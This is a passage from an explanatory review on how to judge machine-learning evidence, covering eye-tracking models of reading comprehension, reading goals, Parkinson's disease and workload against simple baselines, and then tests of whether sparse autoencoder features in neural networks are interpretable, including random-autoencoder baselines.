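A model that always outputs "correct" identifies all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The researchers compared eight models that use gaze with a version of RoBERTa that received only the text. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the text-only model and the best gaze model in each test.

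| Way of reading | Tested on | Text only (%) | Best model with gaze (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | New readers, familiar paragraphs | 63.1 | 64.1 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary | Familiar readers, new paragraphs | 54.8 | 55.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary | New readers, new paragraphs | 55.2 | 57.1 | 1.9 |
| Information seeking | New readers, familiar paragraphs | 63.1 | 63.8 | 0.7 |
| Information seeking | Familiar readers, new paragraphs | 51.8 | 53.8 | 2.0 |
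| Information seeking | New readers, new paragraphs | 50.5 | 55.1 | 4.6 |

The text-only model had no data about the reader, so it made the same prediction for everyone who read the same paragraph and question. It still scored 63% for new readers because its training data included other people's answers to the same questions, so it could learn which ones people tend to get wrong. That helped little with new paragraphs, where the score fell to between 50.5% and 55.2%.

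When tested on new readers, a model given only the text scored nearly as high as the 64% achieved by the model that also used eye movements. Without that comparison, a team could report the 64% as evidence that eye movements reveal comprehension. Two models that used only gaze scored between 49% and 54% in every test.

The small gains in the table are also uncertain. Only the 1.0-point gain for new readers in ordinary reading and the 2.0-point gain for new paragraphs in information seeking were statistically significant. With 48 comparisons (eight models, three kinds of test and two ways of reading), one or two significant results would not be surprising even if gaze added nothing. Picking the best of eight models after the test also inflates the apparent benefit of gaze. The 4.6-point gain was not significant and comes from the smallest kind of test set, which covered about a tenth of the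 recordings.

Gaze was more useful in a harder task, predicting which of the four answers a person would choose. For familiar readers and new paragraphs, the text-only model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The best gaze models scored significantly higher, at 29.4% in ordinary reading and 30.3% in information seeking. For new readers of familiar paragraphs, however, no gaze model beat the text-only one. Eye movements therefore seem to contain some information about what a reader took from a text, but far too little to grade anyone. Models newer than these, which date from 2024, may extract more, but they would also have to beat the text-only baseline.

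### Recognising the reader instead of the reading

Testing on new material doesn't help if the model can get the answer by recognising the person. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Hadar and Berzak, 2024) used recordings from the same experiment to predict whether someone was seeking information or reading normally. Each person read all 54 paragraphs in only one of these ways. A model trained on some of a person's recordings could therefore recognise that person's habits in the others and repeat the label.

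Three models given only gaze data seem to have done this to some extent. One scored 71.5% when familiar readers read new paragraphs, but only 61.0% when new readers read familiar paragraphs. Two others, which received a picture of the gaze path, fell from about 70% to about 64% between the same conditions. By contrast, the text-only model in the comprehension study did better with familiar paragraphs, because it could memorize the questions. A single random split of the recordings would have hidden both problems, since most readers and most paragraphs would have appeared in both training and test data.

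The best single model in the goals study combined the text with the full sequence of fixations. It identified the reader's goal correctly 90.3% of the time overall, and 88.2% of the time when both the reader and the paragraph were new. Total reading time per word, which can be measured with a stopwatch, was enough to identify the goal only 59.0% of the time. The text alone could not be used to predict the goal, because equal numbers of people had read each paragraph in each way. The 31-point gain over reading time mostly holds for new readers and paragraphs, which is good evidence that eye movements differ with the reader's goal.

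### When reading speed does most of the work

Reading time alone is a much stronger baseline when the task is to tell whether someone has read a text before. Meiri, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu?*, used recordings of 180 people who each read ten articles and then reread two. In one version of the task, the model had to classify a single recording as a first or second reading. In an easier version, it had to put a person's two recordings of the same paragraph in order.

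| Task | Guessing (%) | Reading speed alone (%) | Best model with gaze (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recording | 50.0 | 66.6 | 70.2 |
| Two recordings by the same person | 50.0 | 87.7 | 91.4 |

Speed alone accounts for 16.6 of the 20.2 points by which the best model beat guessing on single recordings, and 37.7 of the 41.4 points on pairs. Gaze improved accuracy in both tasks, but a product that used the 91.4% result to advertise "memory detection from eye movements" would get most of its accuracy from speed.

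People read faster as the session went on, and the model also became worse at recognising their first readings. Once the researchers accounted for reading speed, an article's position in the session no longer had a detectable effect. Meiri and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on reading speed or something closely related to it.

Whether speed is a shortcut depends on how people will use the model. Familiarity makes reading faster, so speed is legitimate evidence of it. But people also speed up when they are bored, in a hurry or used to the task, and a model that relies on speed would misclassify a student skimming a new chapter as one who has read it before. Familiarity is hard to separate from these other causes in this experiment, because every second reading came at the end of the session, when people were reading faster anyway. A comparison group that read two new articles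 at the end would show how much of the model's success came from familiarity.

### Removing groups of features

A baseline shows how much gaze adds, but not which part of the gaze recording matters. Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, using a more specific task. Each reader read a paragraph with one of three possible questions in mind, and the model had to pick the right question. It was correct about 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and 48% of the time when both the reader and the text were new.

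The researchers then removed groups of features and retrained the model each time. Unlike ablation in a finished model, retraining shows whether a model can learn the task without those features.

| Input to the model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All features | 49.2 |
| Without the features of individual fixations and saccades | 48.2 |
| Without the gaze totals for each word | 48.7 |
| Without word properties such as frequency | 48.6 |
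| Only word properties, with no gaze measurements | 48.6 |

The model in the last row did better than guessing without any gaze measurements because it still received the words in the order in which the reader had looked at them. Most of the signal was therefore in this order, and the fixation durations and saccade measurements added little. The order partly reflects time, since a word that the reader looked at five times appears in it five times. Even so, it would be misleading to report that this model "reads goals from fixation durations".

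The model's behaviour also agreed with earlier research showing that people with a question in mind spend longer on the relevant part of a text. Annotators had marked the part of each paragraph needed to answer each question, but the model never saw these marks. The model gave the correct question a higher probability when the reader had spent longer on the marked part, and a lower one when the reader had spent longer on the rest. There is no obvious reason why a model that had learned only the habits of individual readers, or the wording of the questions, would behave this way.

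When Hadar and colleagues asked language models to write out the reader's question, much of the apparent success again came from the text. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of two texts overlaps, from 0 to 1. With new readers but familiar paragraphs, a version of Llama 3.1 that received gaze data scored 0.556, and one trained on the text alone scored 0.454. With new paragraphs, where the models could no longer draw on questions they had seen in training, the scores were 0.253 and 0.236, so the gain from gaze fell from about 0.10 to about 0.02.

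### Known signs of Parkinson's disease

Comparison with established science is most useful when the construct has well-documented effects on eye movements. Earlier studies found that people with Parkinson's disease, which reduces movement, make fewer and shorter saccades, fixate for longer, and explore a smaller area when they look freely at pictures. Alcala-Durand, Puerta-Acevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Biomarkers from Visual Explorations*, could therefore check whether their model used these signs in the expected direction.

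Participants looked at six drawings for 15 seconds each. The researchers trained the model on data from 63 patients and 75 healthy people, and tested it on another 15 patients and 19 healthy people. Its inputs included six familiar metrics, such as the number of fixations and the total distance covered by saccades. Other inputs described how the gaze moved in and out of particular regions of each drawing, such as the share of time spent near the right tip of a complicated geometric figure.

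The SHAP values for the familiar metrics were consistent with the effects of Parkinson's. Fewer fixations, longer fixations and less distance covered all pushed the score towards the disease. The 186 region features made up 80% of the total attribution, but only because there were so many of them. On average, each of the six familiar metrics contributed about eight times as much as a region feature.

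The region features were the main reason the model classified nine healthy people as patients and missed two patients. More time spent looking at the right tip of the geometric figure pushed the score towards "healthy", and more time near its centre pushed it towards Parkinson's. Patients' smaller range of eye movements could explain some of this, but it is hard to predict which way each region should push the score. A sensible next step would be to retrain the model without the region features and see whether it makes fewer mistakes on new patients.

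A difference in the expected direction may have a cause other than the disease, such as age. Of the 75 healthy people in the training data, 16 were in a separate young group and the rest matched the patients in age. The median score was 0.27 for the young healthy people and 0.38 for the age-matched ones. The patients had also taken their Parkinson's medication before the test, so the model may have picked up effects of the treatment.

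Alcala-Durand and colleagues then applied the model to 88 people over 50 at high risk of developing Parkinson's. Of these, 42% scored above the threshold for the disease, compared with 28% of healthy people. Their median score was 0.41, compared with 0.36 for all healthy people and 0.38 for healthy people matched to the patients by age. Part of the difference could therefore be due to the young people in the comparison group.

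Other medical evidence gives the score little support so far. Thirty-two of the high-risk participants had brain scans or ultrasound results that pointed to early damage, but they scored no higher than the other 56 (medians of 0.38 and 0.42). The score was also unrelated to loss of smell, constipation, depression and a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's. A score unrelated to early Parkinson's would produce the same results, though the researchers interpret them as a sign that gaze adds information the other markers lack. The researchers are following the participants, which will test whether those with high scores are more likely to develop the disease.

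### Two halves of the brain or four different tasks

Watanabe, Pol and colleagues (2026), in *EyeBrain*, tried to detect from people's eyes whether they were using the left or right half of the brain. Thirty-four people each did four tasks on a computer for ten minutes at a time. The researchers labelled mental arithmetic and essay writing as "left", and drawing in a paint program and watching an orchestra on YouTube as "right". They based these labels on earlier research about what each half does, and did not record brain activity.

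As precautions, they randomised the order of the tasks, tested everyone at the same time of day and kept the room's lighting uniform. They left out gaze position and saccade direction because these depend heavily on the screen layout. They also tested the model on people left out of training, and it reached an F1 score of 0.813. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The 0.894 in the paper's summary covers only the 90-second stretches in which fixations lasted 500 to 750 milliseconds on average, which gave the best result in a comparison of several fixation ranges and stretch lengths.

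The most important feature was the length of the shortest fixation in each stretch of recording. The importance score doesn't show whether very short fixations made the model predict "left" or "right", and the researchers cite no finding that links the shortest fixation to either half of the brain. They included fixation duration because they expected essay writing to require longer fixations than arithmetic. But both are "left" tasks, so a difference between them gives no reason to expect the metric to distinguish the halves of the brain.

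The shortest fixation has simpler explanations. A person who makes more fixations in 90 seconds has more chances to make a very short one, so the minimum partly reflects how busy the screen is. The tracker also records a fixation as shorter than it was if it loses track of the eye partway through. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the tracker's view was often blocked while people drew, and that people moved their heads to look at the keyboard while writing. The feature may therefore measure how people sat and where they put their hands.

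Pupil size has a similar problem. The researchers measured each person's pupils during 45 seconds of a nearly blank screen and subtracted that value from later measurements. This corrects for differences between people, but not for the brightness of each task. A blank canvas in a paint program is usually white, while a concert video is often dark, and they don't report matching the brightness of the four screens. Uniform room lighting doesn't remove this difference.

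Testing on new people can't rule out these explanations, because every new person did the same four tasks on the same four screens. The model could also distinguish the individual tasks, and classified the music task correctly 89% of the time. It often misclassified essay writing as arithmetic. This may be because both tasks use the left half of the brain, but it could also be because both involve looking at words or numbers, while the other two involve looking at pictures.

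A simple check would be to change the labels. Four tasks can form two pairs in three ways, so the researchers could train the same model to separate arithmetic and drawing from writing and music, and then try the remaining pairing. If it did equally well with all three, its success would not be evidence about the brain. For a stronger test, the researchers could train the model on one "left" and one "right" task and test it on the other two, with screens of equal brightness. Ideally, they would also record brain activity, so that the labels didn't depend on the task. As it stands, the experiment supports the claim that pupil and fixation features can distinguish these four activities.

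### Self-ratings and small groups

A model can score well on new people even when it has learned almost nothing. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to judge whether factual claims were true, with correct AI advice, incorrect AI advice or none. They trained models on data from 53 people at a time and tested them on the person left out. They explain that putting trials from the same person in both the training and test data inflates results, because models can use that person's reading speed, fixation style and pupil behaviour.

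In Sun and colleagues' study, gaze contained at most a weak signal about whether a decision was correct. Using gaze alone, five of their seven models predicted correctness with 79% accuracy and an F1 of 0.88, which they treat as robust information about correctness. But people were right in about 79% of cases on average (77% to 82%, depending on the advice), so a model that ignored gaze and always predicted a correct decision would get the same scores. That strategy would have an AUC of 0.5, and the models' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.62.

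The researchers also predicted whether people would rate their mental effort as high or low. The best model using only gaze was right 66% of the time, and the best using only a questionnaire was right 68% of the time. The questionnaire, completed before the experiment, covered age, education, experience with AI and trust in technology. The best model using both reached 73%, so gaze may add something to the questionnaire. But one of the gaze models had an accuracy of 62% and an AUC of 0.51, which is about what a model would get by always answering "high" if 62% of the ratings were high. An accuracy of 66% would be only slightly better than that.

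The meaning of a workload score also depends on how researchers define the label. Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, recorded 18 controllers in a simulator with light, moderate and heavy traffic. The controllers rated their own workload from 1 to 10. The plan was to use the scale's own categories, in which 1 to 3 means the controller can handle the situation without major disturbance, and 7 to 9 means working with reduced awareness. Very few ratings were above 4, so after seeing the data and talking to the controllers, the researchers redefined "low" as 1, "medium" as 2 or 3, and "high" as 4 or more.

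The models reached an F1 of 0.870 for two levels of workload and 0.788 for three. These results are promising for ordinary variation in workload but provide little evidence about dangerous overload, because "high" begins at a rating that, on the original scale, describes situations a controller could still manage by reducing capacity. Heavier traffic also puts more aircraft on the screen, which gives a controller more places to look regardless of how hard the work feels. A useful baseline would predict the ratings from the number of aircraft alone. If adding gaze data did not improve those predictions, the airport could estimate workload without an eye tracker.

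Lemetti and colleagues evaluated the models with stratified cross-validation, which divides the data into parts with similar proportions of each workload level. Stratifying by level does not ensure that each controller's data stays in one part. The scores indicate how well the models would work on new controllers only if the split also does this.

The number of people tested limits what any of these studies can support. In the Parkinson's test, the model correctly identified 13 of the 15 patients (87%, 95% confidence interval about 62% to 96%) and 10 of the 19 healthy people (53%, 95% confidence interval about 32% to 73%). The model could therefore be a fairly useful screening tool, or it could wrongly flag two thirds of healthy people. A sample of this size can justify a larger study, but it is too small to establish an error rate for use in a clinic.

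Long recordings don't make up for having few participants. *AutoSIGHT* predicts expertise in spotting fake or abnormal irises. On people left out of training, its AUC was 0.751 after 5 seconds of gaze and 0.831 after up to 30 seconds, but the data came from only 6 experts and 53 non-experts. The experts were researchers and eye specialists, while the non-experts were students and university staff, so the groups may also have differed in age or in familiarity with laboratory tests. Each expert contributed many stretches of gaze, but cutting the recordings into more pieces would make the results more precise only for those six people. Testing whether the model recognises expertise in general would require more experts, as well as non-experts of a similar age and background.

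## Testing whether people can recognise an unnamed feature

People can question an eye-tracking metric because it has a name. With an unnamed feature inside a neural network, reviewers first have to find out what it responds to. For example, they need to know that a feature detects hospital tags before they can reject it for that reason. Recognising a feature doesn't by itself make it legitimate.

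### Why one neuron responds to several things

Single neurons would be the simplest features to test, but many respond to things that seem unrelated, such as tigers and cars. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each feature by switching on a different pair. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six features, but each neuron helps represent three of them. If neurons 1 and 2 represent tigers and neurons 1 and 3 represent cars, neuron 1 responds to both. Later layers can still distinguish a tiger from a car by whether neuron 2 or neuron 3 is on. The scheme fails when many features are present at once, because all four neurons are then on. It therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

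Real layers have thousands of neurons, which vary in how strongly they activate instead of being either on or off. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the general version of the idea. A space with many dimensions has far more directions that are almost perpendicular to each other than it has dimensions. A network can give each feature one of these directions with only slight interference between features.

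Whether a neuron's triggers count as unrelated also depends on which concepts people have names for. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat all the inputs that activate a neuron as one concept, which may have no human name. This doesn't help a reviewer who has to describe the neuron in words, so researchers look for units that match human concepts more closely.

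### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It takes the activations a that a layer produces for one input, and calculates a strength for each entry i in its dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · a + cᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset cᵢ. The entry fires (has a strength above zero) only if the activations point far enough in the direction of wᵢ. The autoencoder then reconstructs the activations from the entries that fire:

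â = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + fₘ·dₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction that entry i represents, b is a constant, and m is usually many times the number of neurons. The equation has almost the same form as the weighted sum of a layer's features, except that the directions d are the autoencoder's estimates of the network's own directions φ.

Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise the average of this loss over many inputs:

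loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the entries that fire, and λ sets its weight. Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise tiny strengths and long directions could keep the penalty low.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and every direction has length 1. One reconstruction uses two entries, with strengths of 3 and 1, and has a squared error of 2, so its loss is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Another uses eight entries with a total strength of 9. Its squared error is only 0.5, but its loss is 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. Training therefore favours the reconstruction with two entries. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest entries for each input.

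The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 fired on an average token, and about 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. One entry fires on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

The loss does not favour entries that match human concepts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single entry of the kind defined above can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all the others. Other concepts need a combination of entries, and some cannot be separated even then.

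An autoencoder's features also depend on the random starting point of training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding that repeated training runs share only about 30% of their features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained two autoencoders on each of six image models and found close matches for 50% to 84% of the features, depending on the model. A feature that a reviewer describes in one autoencoder may therefore be missing from another trained on the same model.

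### A forced-choice test and its flaw

Earlier studies tested recognition with a forced choice. A participant looks at some images that activate a neuron strongly and some that activate it very little, and then picks which of two new images also activates it strongly. A participant who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average.

Colin and colleagues noticed that people can find the answer by elimination. If the images that barely activate the neuron all show corn, and one of the two new images also shows corn, a participant can correctly choose the other without knowing what the neuron responds to.

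To measure how much elimination helps, they repeated the test on two image models from an earlier study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000). People still did better than guessing, even though these images carry almost no information about the neuron.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
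| Informative examples (earlier study) | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference (points) | 23.0 | 26.4 |

With uninformative examples, the 62 people tested on ResNet-50 and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32 both scored significantly above 50%. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to understand because its neurons were easier to guess by elimination. Scores for ViT-B/32 improved more over its own baseline.

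The corrected ranking is less certain than the flaw in the original scores. If the correction uses the share of available points gained above the baseline, instead of the difference from it, the two models are nearly level: ResNet-50 gained 23 of 40 points (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9%). With either correction, the original scores can't be used to rank the models. Teams running a forced-choice test on their own features should include the uninformative version, since a score of 60% may mean that people learned nothing from the examples.

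### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants cannot answer by elimination. In both, the participant first studies a synthetic image generated to activate a sparse autoencoder feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it fires in each photograph. In the clicking task, the participant then clicks where they expect the feature to fire in a new photograph. In the description task, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

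The researchers score each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the percentile of the activation at the clicked pixel (as a fraction from 0 to 1), and p_μ the percentile of the photograph's mean activation. The score is:

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If the mean activation is at the 70th percentile and the click is at the 85th, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75. A click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. The formula is meant to make scores comparable between features with very different heatmaps, such as one that fires in a small spot and one that fires across half the image.

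A score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance, is actually what a person gets for clicking on a spot of average activation. Random clicks in the example would average 0.40, because 70% of the pixels lie below the mean. If the mean were at the 90th percentile, as it might be for a feature confined to a small spot, random clicks would average 0.30. A person could also do well by always clicking on the main object, so this test needs a version with uninformative examples too.

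The study covered six vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. The researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction on each photograph. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed quality checks.

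| Model | Clicking score (out of 100) | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Plausibility measures how well a description matches the parts of the nine photographs where the feature fires most strongly. A description of some other feature would score about 0.19. The researchers calculated plausibility with a version of CLIP. CLIP is also one of the six models under test, but they got similar results with six other scoring models. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

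ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on clicking, plausibility and agreement, although the foundation models classify images more accurately. The size of its lead is uncertain, because the heatmaps only estimate where a feature fires. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

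People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but located those features least accurately and agreed about them least. Their descriptions of these features were the second least plausible of the six. Reviewers who are asked whether they understand a feature could therefore express the most confidence about the features they understand worst. A team should instead ask them to predict where the feature fires in new images, and count the errors.

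Features that fire in a small area were easier to recognise. Across the six models, the correlation between how concentrated the features were and how well people clicked was 0.91. But some shortcuts are spread out, such as the texture a scanner leaves over a whole X-ray. A low clicking score may mean only that the feature has no particular location, and the model may still depend on it.

### Descriptions written by language models

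Even with 377 participants, Colin and colleagues could test only 545 to 1,305 features in each model. To cover larger dictionaries, researchers use language models to write and check feature descriptions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a typical version of this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They give the language model GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature, and it writes a short description of the feature, such as "math expressions". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini receives this description and 100 other texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the second copy is right about 46 of the activating texts and 44 of the others, the description scores 0.90, while guessing would give 0.50.

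Scores of this kind are repeatable. Chanin scored one autoencoder five times with different random choices and got an average of 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. He calculates that if two autoencoders are scored once each, their scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some other measures of autoencoder quality on artificial data with known features, but he couldn't check description scores this way because the artificial features have no meaning that a language model could put into words.

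The method is harder to apply to images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have one model caption every square. A language model then describes the feature from these captions and predicts how strongly the feature fires in each square of other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on what the captions described.

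In a survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, people did the same task for two features, one that fired on branches and one that fired on water. Images that were easy for the language model also tended to be easy for people, with a correlation of 0.62. The survey had only 16 participants and 14 usable images, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.87.

Their results also show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee features that anyone can describe. All 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset explained at least 89% of the variance in the activations, but none had an average description score above 0.44. Some of the low scores may be due to the model-generated captions, which leave out visual detail. A feature that fires on a faint texture would score badly if the texture never appeared in the captions.

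### Coffee, coffins and missed examples

A feature's description can leave out things that the feature fires on, or include things that it doesn't fire on. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found examples of the first problem in public autoencoders for Meta's language model Llama 3.1. The automatic description of one feature was "references to coffee", but the feature fires on the token "coff", so it responds to "coffin" as well as "coffee".

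Ronge and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing the feature while the model continued a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it used words such as "casket". Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, fires on other words that contain "mor". A third, described as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fires on "exposure" in a passage about photography.

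These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is. The same researchers found a different coffee feature, in an earlier layer, that behaves much as its description suggests. It fires on "espresso" as well as "coffee", works in German and Japanese, and responds more strongly the more closely a sentence relates to coffee. Even this feature misses some coffee terms, such as "ristretto" and "crema".

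The usual description score can easily miss the coffin error because it compares texts that activate the feature with random texts, few of which contain a coffin. If most of the activating texts are about coffee, the description will still predict them well. Templeton and colleagues checked a few features more directly by having the language model Claude 3 Opus grade activating texts from 0 (the description is irrelevant) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). A sentence about a coffin should get a 0. A team could also write texts that share a word's spelling but not its meaning, and check whether the feature fires on them.

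In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts, asked for 10 new ones like them, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire. They left out the feature's automatic description because a vague one could produce unsuitable texts, and the feature's failure to fire on those would lower its score.

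They applied the test to 2,061 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Of these, 1,347 had a description score of at least 0.9. Most were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

The new texts might have been poor examples of the features, so people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it. They rated 79% of the non-activating texts as indistinguishable from the activating ones. Activating texts got the same rating 83% of the time, so the features were failing to activate on suitable examples.

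One known cause is that a specific feature can fire in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on a text about algebra because a separate algebra feature does. This may partly explain why larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity: 0.85 to 0.87 with a million dictionary entries, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that need a long context, so these averages describe the simpler and more common features.

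A model can keep using a shortcut after a developer switches off the feature that detects it, if that feature has low sensitivity. Suppose a feature fires on only half of the hospital tags in a set of X-rays. A reviewer would correctly describe it as a tag detector, and a developer could switch it off, but the model might still respond to the other tags through features that nobody had reviewed.

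### Random features that also score well

A good description score shows that a description predicts when a feature fires, but the network may not have learned that feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) erased what Pythia language models had learned by replacing their weights with random values, then trained autoencoders on the activations. The feature descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained models, particularly for the larger models. The scores fell to around chance only in a control where each word got new random numbers every time it appeared.

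Even without learning anything, a random network responds consistently to each word, so it can produce features that are easy to describe, such as one that fires only on the word "bank". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The description scores hardly reflected this difference.

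Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and made the autoencoder partly random instead. They tested three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the directions dᵢ keep random values throughout training.
- Frozen encoder: the weights wᵢ keep random values, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each entry.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

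The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The soft-frozen version came closest to the fully trained ones. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the entries scored above 0.7.

The researchers also used three common measures. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how accurately the best single entry detects a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing entries can alter one fact without altering related facts, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The table gives averages over three training runs for one of the designs.

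| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The main figures for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different baselines. Across all the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The gap of 0.03 in description scores is also larger than the 0.016 that Chanin found necessary for a similar score on the same layer. Training therefore seems to help, but much less than one would expect if these scores measured how well an autoencoder had found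 the network's own features.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other, meaningful direction, so training can still shape it a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by raising the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. Even directions kept this close to their random starting values did fairly well, with the causal editing score falling only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

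### What the random baselines undermine

These results undermine the idea that if people or language models can describe a feature, it must come from the network. Language has many recurring patterns, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions will pick up some of them. For example, Korznikov and colleagues found entries in their partly random autoencoders that fired on measurements and quantities, or on words for kindness.

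The descriptions may still be correct. If the description "measurements and quantities" predicts when an entry fires on new texts, people can recognise that entry, regardless of how its direction arose. A developer has to test separately whether the model's output depends on the entry, by changing it.

Researchers on both sides mostly accept the findings but disagree about what they imply. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the use of them. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers considered the earlier result on random networks valid but partly due to the scoring method. This report is second-hand, but it fits with Heap and colleagues' finding that the scores gave full credit to features for single words. A team can account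 for this problem by training a partly random autoencoder on its own model and reporting how much higher the fully trained one scores.

The experiments on artificial data raise a different concern, that an autoencoder may leave features out. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 features, gave each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and mixed about 20 of them into each example. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

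The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, and fitting 3,200 of them into 100 dimensions makes the task hard. Autoencoders did better on the artificial data that Chanin used, where the average similarity between each learned direction and its best-matching true direction was mostly between 0.56 and 0.79. TopK's advantage may also be specific to artificial data, because its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one on real activations.

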